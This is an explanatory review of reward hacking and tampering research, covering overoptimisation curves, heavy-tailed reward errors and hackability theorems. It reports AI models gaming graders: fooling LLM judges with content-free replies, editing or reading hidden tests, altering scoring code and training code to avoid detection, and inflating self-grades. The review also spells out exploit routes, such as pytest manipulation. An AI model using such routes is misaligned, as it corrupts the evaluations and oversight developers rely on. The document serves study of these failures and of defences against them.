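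Gao and colleagues produced the standard measurements in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and supply the true reward. They then trained other reward models on its judgements, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and used these to pick the answers. As n grew, the true reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the results fitted

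true reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at n = 32, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 60,000. Replacing the language model that wrote the answers with one five times larger barely changed the divergence at which true reward peaked.

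Khalaf and colleagues found the same rise and fall in more recent experiments. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, then used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where hacking appeared, observed reward kept rising as the number of answers grew, while true reward peaked and then declined. The researchers call the peak the hacking threshold.

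Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured true reward more directly, by checking whether the chosen answer was correct. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the candidate answers, and an openly available reward model chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500 problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The language model had not changed, but the reward model chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unusual answers, unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their evidence comes from one small language model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to stronger systems.

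Khalaf and colleagues call one of their theorems "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true reward to keep improving as n grows. They conclude that under certain conditions, which best-of-n satisfies, true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. That looks too strong for bounded true rewards in general. In the worked example, true value rises until about 900 outputs, collapses, and rises again near a trillion, and capping the values at some large number would not remove either turn. The conclusion does hold if true reward, plotted against the score, turns only once. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) concludes that best-of-n can be optimal by one common measure if the designer tunes n well, but that a larger n makes it more likely to select outputs on which the learned and true rewards disagree.

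The right n also depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. If the system may move at most K nats from its base, its average gain in true reward satisfies

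gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K applies even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. For best-of-1,000, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.44σ, close to the 3.24σ that a perfect judge would achieve. The limit from M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. The bound does not depend on the total number of possible answers, so a larger output space gives the system more answers to choose from but no more information for choosing among them.

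Extra data raises the possible gain slowly. When M is the limiting factor, doubling that gain requires raising 1 + 2pM to the fourth power, so a designer with 500 relevant comparisons would need about 500 billion. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because a system that increases K faster risks optimising the reward model's mistakes.

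In all these experiments, the reward model read and scored text answers. The answers could not alter the scoring, so the failures were reward gaming rather than tampering. They are still relevant to tampering because selection favours high scores, whatever their cause.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Normal errors alone cannot explain the falls in true reward. When true value and error are independent and normal, the formula for V always assigns the same share of a higher score to true value, so true reward can only rise. Gao and colleagues concluded from their own curves that either the errors had a different distribution or something besides random noise contributed.

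One possibility is that large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. An error X is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, that is, if for every t > 0

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

They model selection by keeping only outputs whose score V + X, the true value plus an error, is above some threshold, and then raising the threshold. They assume that V and X are independent. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to that of a random output. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.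 "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation fails to raise the average true value, whether or not that leads to disaster.

Whether high-scoring outputs tend to be good depends on the most likely way to reach a high score. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 10, so high-scoring outputs tend to be good as well as lucky. Now suppose V is still normal but X is heavy-tailed, with a density proportional to 1/x⁴ for large errors. A score of 100 is then more than 200,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 0 and an error of 100 as from a true value of 5 and an error of 95, because good outputs are rare and need almost as large an error as mediocre ones to reach 100.

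Tampering resembles a heavy tail because its score doesn't depend on doing the task well. In the worked example, an output that doesn't tamper has less than a one in a trillion chance of scoring 10 or more. Tampering raises the chance of such a score to one in 10,000. It can also produce far higher scores, since an output that overwrites a reward stored as a signed 32-bit integer can set it to 2,147,483,647.

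A system with finitely many outputs has a largest score, so its scores can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Tampering can produce such a distribution, but a single fixed tampering score, like the 10 in the example, adds a bump rather than a true tail.

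Heavy tails also make limits on KL divergence less effective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose a system produces a tampering output 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is about 0.036 nats, regardless of the reward for tampering. If that reward is a billion, the average reward rises by almost 10 million.

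A cap on the reward rules out heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues suggest it as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap would not necessarily stop tampering, because selection will still favour tampering if it always reaches the cap and honest work rarely does. This happened with the cleaning robot whose score could never exceed 1.0.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also scored 16,000 passages written by a language model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings whose Starling scores were too high. The best one scored only about 2 points above ordinary text, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over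 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

The search found no extreme errors in a space of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so a huge output space does not by itself produce them. It covered only a tiny part of that space, and extreme errors may lie elsewhere. But when a reward model only reads a string and computes a number, the string has little opportunity to set that number directly. The results could be very different for an agent that can edit the file holding its score.

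If the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments were light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues think true reward fell because the errors were not independent of true value. In their example, the score is correct on average at every level of quality. Middling outputs, with a true value V between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a variance of 4, while very good and very bad outputs have no error. An extreme score is then far more likely to come from a middling output with a lucky error than from a superb output with an accurate score, so the average true value of the top scorers approaches 0. This could easily happen in practice, since people and reward models judge some sorts of work more reliably than others.

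### Hackable pairs of rewards

All these models need assumptions about how errors are distributed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from a simpler question, which is whether raising the observed reward could ever lower the true one. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π collects on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π and an environment, if Π contains policies π and π′ with

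J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms, but the observed reward counts only the attic. If the robot's only policies are to clean nothing, the attic, or the attic and bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable because they never rank two of these policies in opposite orders. Adding a fourth policy, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, makes them hackable, because it has a higher true reward than cleaning the attic alone (2 against 1) but a lower observed reward (0 against 1).

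Adding policies cannot make hackable rewards unhackable. If the rewards rank two policies in Π in opposite orders, any set Π′ that includes all of Π also contains those two policies, so the rewards are still hackable relative to Π′. New actions enlarge the set of policies, because the system can still follow its old policies by ignoring the new actions. As long as the old policies still earn the same rewards, adding actions can therefore create hackability but not remove it. Removing it requires changing the rewards or removing policies.

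Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a second reward function that is unhackable with the first and still useful, meaning that it prefers some policies to others without merely copying the first function's ranking.

However, if the robot can use any stochastic policy, which chooses each action with some probability, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

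Suppose the cleaning robot's observed reward now counts only the attic and the bedroom. Among the eight policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms, this reward is unhackable with respect to the true reward. But a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a true reward of 2 and an observed reward of 1, while one that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and otherwise does nothing averages 1.2 on both. The worse robot therefore gets the higher observed reward. Whenever the two rewards rank policies differently at all, mixing policies in different proportions can produce such a reversal.

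The erratic robot has no new actions and can't affect anything it couldn't affect before, and nobody would expect training to produce it. This shows how strict the definition is, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their result rules out a general guarantee of safety for an imperfect reward over all policies, so a designer has to restrict the policies or the optimisation. It provides no estimate of how likely or how harmful hacking would be.

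### How many bits a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe for a very capable agent, which is part of what hackability leaves out. In their model, the designer fixes a reward r̂ before knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns the environment and picks the policy that maximises r̂. The true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

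Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. V₀ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot running an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best average true reward from an agent that understands its environment but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might change the world beyond recognition, so they expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call any average true reward below it catastrophic.

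Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that r̂ must contain about r\* for the agent to reach the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / max p_att) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards. If the designer conveys r\* to the agent in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with V̄, and D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins:

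D(a‖b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This KL factor reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million, the factor is about 9 bits. It grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so lowering V̄ + σ̄/2 to one in a trillion raises it only to about 19 bits.

The attainability factor, 1 / max p_att, can be much larger. For each outcome, p_att is the probability that an agent that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. If the agent probably can't achieve a given safe outcome, the designer needs to list alternatives. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million before finding one that is. With a KL factor of 9 bits, the message would need at least 9 million bits, or about 1.1 megabytes.

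Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. The agent's reward counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. The agent games the reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, which reduces the count, and tampers with it by modifying the simulator so that the code still passes.

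The terabyte figure is questionable because it is the length of a full description of one outcome, whereas the KL factor measures only how many bits it takes to narrow all outcomes down to a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, this would take about ten bits, however long the full description. The KL factor would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

Even more importantly, the designer may not have to list outcomes separately. Theorem 1 assumes that the outcomes' true rewards are independent and identically distributed, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people's preferences about different outcomes are related. For example, someone who wants the lights to stay on wants this across an enormous number of outcomes that differ in irrelevant details. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent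 of what the agent can attain.

Marklund and colleagues try to relax the assumption that outcomes are independent in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps the same form but uses the chance of attaining a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so when one member of a group is unattainable, the others usually are too.

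That is plausible for small groups of near-identical outcomes, but less so for broad ones. An agent can attain a group whenever it can attain any member, and a broad group has many members. If some broad group of safe outcomes were attainable in 90% of environments, the attainability factor would be at most 1.1. Much therefore depends on whether a designer can describe such a group without leaving loopholes, which the theorem doesn't settle. Aouad and colleagues also treat rewards as independent. Their formula fits well when a large reward model supplies the preferences, so the assumption may be a reasonable approximation for some purposes, but they were predicting average gains on ordinary prompts rather than catastrophes.

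In Theorem 1, actions matter only through the outcomes they make attainable. Adding a thousand buttons that all do the same thing as an existing one therefore leaves the bound unchanged. If nothing the agent does affects the outcome, maximising the wrong reward is no worse than acting without information. V̄ then equals V₀, which leaves no gap in which to place the threshold, so the theorem does not apply. This agrees with the example of the chess program, whose moves can't change how the software records who won.

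More reach doesn't always raise the bound. If an agent could bring about any outcome in any environment, p_att would be 1 and the designer would need to identify only one safe outcome. The bound is highest when the agent can do a great deal but the designer can't predict which outcomes will be available. The bound applies only to a reward that the designer fixes in advance and the agent maximises fully. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works, and they prove separately that even a reward with little information can help if the agent optimises it gently enough.

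### Finer control in a traffic simulation

Best-of-n experiments vary how many candidates the system compares but draw them all from the same output space. Pan and colleagues came closer to enlarging the space in their traffic simulation, described earlier, which rounds accelerations to a step size ε. Halving ε keeps every old acceleration and adds new ones in between, so the agent has all its previous policies and many more. Yet true reward fell with the smaller steps, while observed reward stayed roughly constant.

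This is not quite the result we would expect from selection. In the worked example, comparing more outputs raised the observed score even as true value collapsed. Here the extra precision barely raised the agent's reward, yet traffic got worse. The finer actions may have allowed policies that scored about the same but served drivers less well, and training would not have steered the agent away from them. If so, the larger output space still exposed a flaw in the reward, even though the agent did not find a higher-scoring exploit.

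The failure was gaming, because accelerating a car changes the traffic but not how the reward is calculated. The result also comes from a single environment. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They treated resolution as one kind of optimisation power and tested other kinds in other environments. In a simulated epidemic, giving the agent more accurate infection data slightly lowered true reward. In the Atari game Riverraid, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it.

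The environments Pan and colleagues tested give little support to a simple rule that more actions magnify errors in the reward. The epidemic agent has only three actions, which are to tighten restrictions, loosen them or leave them alone. Yet when the researchers varied the size of the agent's network, true reward dropped under one of the two flawed rewards they tried. In Riverraid, which has eighteen actions, true reward did not drop under either of the two flawed rewards. This is not a controlled comparison, because the environments differ in many other ways, but the content of the reward mattered more than the number of actions.

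Later work separates factors that the traffic test combines. Khalaf, Yu and their colleagues measured best-of-n sampling and found that true reward fell as the number of candidates grew, even though the outputs and the reward model stayed the same. Metoyer kept the number of actions in a set of puzzles at seven and changed what one action could reach, which had a much larger effect on learning. An experimenter could test tampering the way Pan and colleagues tested gaming by giving an agent a fixed route to its reward signal and varying only how finely it could act.

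## Language models with free text, tools and access to their graders

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software that receives the text determines what it can affect. A program may read a single letter from it, pass it to another model for grading, run it as code, or carry it out as commands to tools. Each step from one of these uses to the next enlarges the output space and usually also gives the outputs a new way to affect the reward.

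In the narrowest case, a multiple-choice test, the model returns A, B, C or D, and a program compares the letter with an answer key. A test of 100 questions allows 4^100 different answer sheets, but none of them can alter the key. The model can still game the test. For example, if C is correct more often than the other letters, the model can beat chance by always choosing C.

This protection depends on software that restricts the model to four letters. If the model writes freely and a program searches its text for the chosen letter, the model can exploit mistakes in that program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests language models that use tools, includes such parser exploits in one of its six categories of reward hacking.

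### Free text read by a judge

An answer of 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 8,300 bits. There are many ways to word a correct answer, so checking for an exact match isn't enough. Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's response, then returns YES or NO. The model earns a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Any text that produces a YES earns the reward, whether or not it answers the question.

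Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it wrote openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these as correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on questions from five reasoning datasets, using ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. They counted every YES verdict as a false positive.

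| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current models. The experiment does show that an exploit can be as short as a single colon, so a limit on the length of answers would not have prevented it.

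Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average false-positive rate on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to grade open-ended answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable, and raised the rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

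The researchers also retrained two judges on 160,000 ordinary graded examples plus 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong, each the first sentence of a model-written solution. The smaller retrained judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. The ten test responses were not in its training data, so it had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the tests covered only responses of a similar kind, and a free-text output space contains many other phrases to try. For instance, "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K questions.

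Fooling a judge with a colon is gaming, but a response that contained instructions to the judge would be closer to tampering. The designer assumes that the judge will grade the response, not follow instructions in it.

Reward models that score style or preference have similar flaws. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. As with best-of-n sampling, optimisation favoured what the reward model overrated, and models trained on its scores learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, several of which mentioned creatures excessively.

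### Letting the model set its own grade

A system can also let the model grade itself. Africa and Ting worked out when an agent that can control its reward this way should do so. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their result rests on three assumptions.

1. Some action w manipulates the reward channel and always gives an expected observed reward of 1.
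2. No task-focused action gives an expected observed reward above r, where r is less than 1.
3. Action w is available in every state.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. An agent that always chooses w earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ) and is the most that any policy can earn. An agent that takes one task-focused action and then behaves as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

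1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0.

The best policy therefore tampers from the first step, however patient the agent is. As with the cleaning robot, the number of honest actions makes no difference. Tampering loses its advantage only if honest work reliably earns a reward of 1.

In their language-model version, each output consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. A model can write an excellent answer and still give itself full marks, so the argument predicts inflated grades but not necessarily bad answers. However, a model that gives itself full marks regardless of quality gets no reward for improving its answers.

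Africa and Ting trained models under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

This design separates the size of the output space from what the outputs can affect. In the Honest condition, the model also outputs a grade, which has no effect on the reward. The Selfgrade condition uses the same prompt and output space, but the grade affects the reward.

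The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models. Each trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples of a task. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. Inflation for summaries was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so connecting the grade to the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film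 reviews and arithmetic.

Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Part of it may come from comparing two scales, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference and so get a low ROUGE score. This mismatch affects the Honest and Selfgrade conditions alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two separate sources of reward. However, accuracy earned no reward under Selfgrade, so it seems simpler to suppose that the model kept an ability it had before training. Africa and Ting also warn that disconnecting grades from the reward may not stop a more capable model from inflating them, since it could do so to influence whether people deploy it.

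### Code that the grader runs

When the answer is a program, the grader usually runs it and checks the results. Unlike a judge model, which only reads its input, this grader executes the model's output on the same computer that calculates the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes how a submission can exploit this in pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. Pytest runs the submitted code and loads other files submitted with it, so a submission can change the reported result without solving the problem. The researchers also used a stricter grader that runs the solution without pytest and compares its output as text. This blocks the three exploits they studied, even though a model can still write the same code.

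An agent that can run commands may also be able to read or edit the tests before it submits anything. *FrogNano* (2026) evaluates a small coding agent that has network access and can run any command. Before grading, the evaluation software discards the agent's changes to the hidden test files and installs the correct versions. The evaluation records separately whether the agent attempted reward hacking and whether the attempt was effective, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the reward. An agent that weakens one of the hidden tests has attempted to tamper, but its edit does not affect the reward.

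### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, varied a model's access to its tests while keeping the tasks the same. They took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a changed test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2, or require both answers at once. They told the model to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if it found a mistake in them. Any solution that passed had therefore broken the rules, so the pass rate directly measured cheating.

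The harder version used 349 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects. By default, the agent could read and edit the tests. When the tests contradicted themselves, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. When the tests instead had a single altered value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these problems, but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter, self-contained problems where it had no tools.

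Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests in two ways. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those problems but reduced cheating by less. Read-only access worked best for models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by changing the tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the contradictory problems. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of strategies, including some that read-only access does not prevent, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result.

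The researchers made the tests read-only by restoring the original files before scoring, so an agent's edits no longer affected the result. When the tests are hidden, the model can still write any of the same cheating programs, but it no longer knows which wrong answer the tests require. It could still pass by guessing that answer, and the few successes with hidden tests seem to have come from solutions written broadly enough to satisfy unexpected tests.

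Agents also cheated more on the SWE-bench problems when they had a full set of tools, including a text editor and Python, than when they could only run shell commands. Shell commands can already edit files and run programs, so the extra tools made these actions easier but didn't obviously let the agents do anything new. The researchers suspect that developers train models mostly with such tools, which makes the models more inclined to cheat when they have them. The full set also improved performance on the original problems, so it may have made the agents more effective at everything, including cheating.

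Cheating also depended on the prompt and on whether models could ask for help. On the contradictory version of the shorter problems, changing the prompt from the loosest wording to the strictest reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench problems, letting models stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Asking for help is an additional output, so a larger output space can be safer if the new output lets the model respond honestly to a task it can't complete.

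### Closing a route or forbidding it

In Thaman's benchmark, unlike ImpossibleBench, every task has an honest solution. In one task, the model must find certain identification codes in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls to do properly. In one run, o3 found a folder of the grader's data that contained the finished list, and copied the list using only two tool calls. When Thaman removed the folder from the agent's environment, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple protections of this kind reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. They did not reduce task success.

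Copying an answer leaves the grader intact, so it is not reward tampering. The comparison is still relevant to reach, because it shows that agents could do the work but took a shortcut when one was available.

Training also affects how often a model uses such a route. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but had much more reinforcement learning afterwards. Given the same tasks and tools, V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Reinforcement learning alone may not explain the gap, because the models differ in all their later training and each faced only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

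In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. They varied only what they told the agent about the folder and recorded every time an agent opened those files. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them, so some of these agents may not have broken any rule they knew of.

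When the prompt mentioned a possible vulnerability and asked the agent to avoid it, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. When the prompt told the agent not to read that particular folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never did, while Gemini still did so in 16.3% of runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 found a loophole, reasoning that the prompt had forbidden it to read the files but not to run them. MIRI lists a similar failure, in which a model reward hacked in 95% of cases when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended, compared with 80% under the original prompt.

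A written rule does not change what the agent can reach, so its effect depends on how the agent responds. Removing a folder works on every agent, but only if the designer knows the folder is a problem. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the vague warning as the most realistic test.

They also ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. Because of differences like this, it is risky to predict how a model will use one route from how it used another, and a single score for its general willingness to cheat would miss them.

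The two studies' results also differ on task difficulty. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on problems whose original versions were easier. This is probably because the two kinds of cheating take different amounts of work. Opening a planted file is equally easy on every task, so it saves more effort when the honest solution is difficult. But to pass an impossible test in a large software project, the agent may need to understand much of the code.

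### Models that learn to tamper

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), language models occasionally rewrote their own reward function, although none of their training tasks had taught them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues add that the models sometimes also altered their training code to avoid detection.

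The training tasks therefore gave the model a more general tendency to exploit whatever determined its score, so small loopholes in one environment may make tampering more likely in another where the model's outputs can affect more things.

Thaman describes later studies that found wider effects. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on many low-stakes examples of reward hacking. The models then hacked rewards in new settings, and some also behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack rewards in coding environments sometimes went on to deceive or act in ways resembling sabotage. Certain changes to training reduced these effects. Both studies examine what happens after a model has found an exploit, so they don't measure how the size of the output space affects its chance of finding one.

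### Evidence from tests and incidents

Evaluators have also found reward hacking in advanced models while testing for something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes models that modified tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work. METR had designed the tasks to resist cheating and had tried them on people and language-model agents. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and correctly identified them as something users would not want, so METR doubts that they had misunderstood the task.

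Some of these cases are clearly reward tampering, such as when a model edited the scoring code. Zhong and colleagues also mention a case of input tampering from METR's tests, in which a model interfered with the timing function that the scoring relied on.

Other evaluators report very different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking exercises with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. The US standards agency, NIST, looked for models that solved SWE-bench problems by finding a newer version of the code. It found two cases across 498 problems, both involving o3. NIST counted one specific shortcut and the UK institute counted many, so the figures don't show that either set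 of models was more honest. The NIST result does show that a model can have access to a shortcut and rarely use it.

METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

The increase from less than 1% in Denison and colleagues' experiment to 78% or more on ImpossibleBench in 2026 does not show the effect of larger output spaces, because the two studies measured different behaviour and the later models were more capable, had different training and used different tools. The effect of access is clearest where researchers changed little else, as when Africa and Ting connected a grade to the reward or Thaman removed a folder. Those experiments used routes that the researchers already knew about. METR's cases add evidence that agents can find routes in graders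 that their designers had tried to secure.

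## Limiting the outputs a system may give

Removing a folder or restoring a test file closes one route to the reward, but the system can still look for others. A designer can instead list in advance every output the system may give. The low-bandwidth Oracle, for example, answers each question by choosing from such a list.

### Choosing from a permitted list

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's starting model, the Oracle chooses the output e because e leads to its release and so to the maximum reward. Their low-bandwidth design restricts the Oracle to a list L of permitted outputs, which excludes e. The Oracle still maximises its expected reward, but it now does so by picking the highest-scoring ordinary answer. The argument assumes the reward is episodic, so the Oracle gains nothing from events after the question is settled.

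Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, gives the example of picking stocks. L is a list of companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the coming year. The Oracle names a company o. At the end of the year the designer ranks all the companies, with r(o) = 1 for the best performer and r(o) = |L| for the worst, and gives the Oracle the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

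With five companies, the possible rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Armstrong also suggests R(o) = 1/r(o), which puts more weight on finding the winner. Suppose one company is certain to come second, while another has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last. Under the first formula, the expected rewards for naming them are 0.75 and 0.6, so the Oracle names the company that is certain to come second. Under 1/r(o), the expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.68, so it names the other company.

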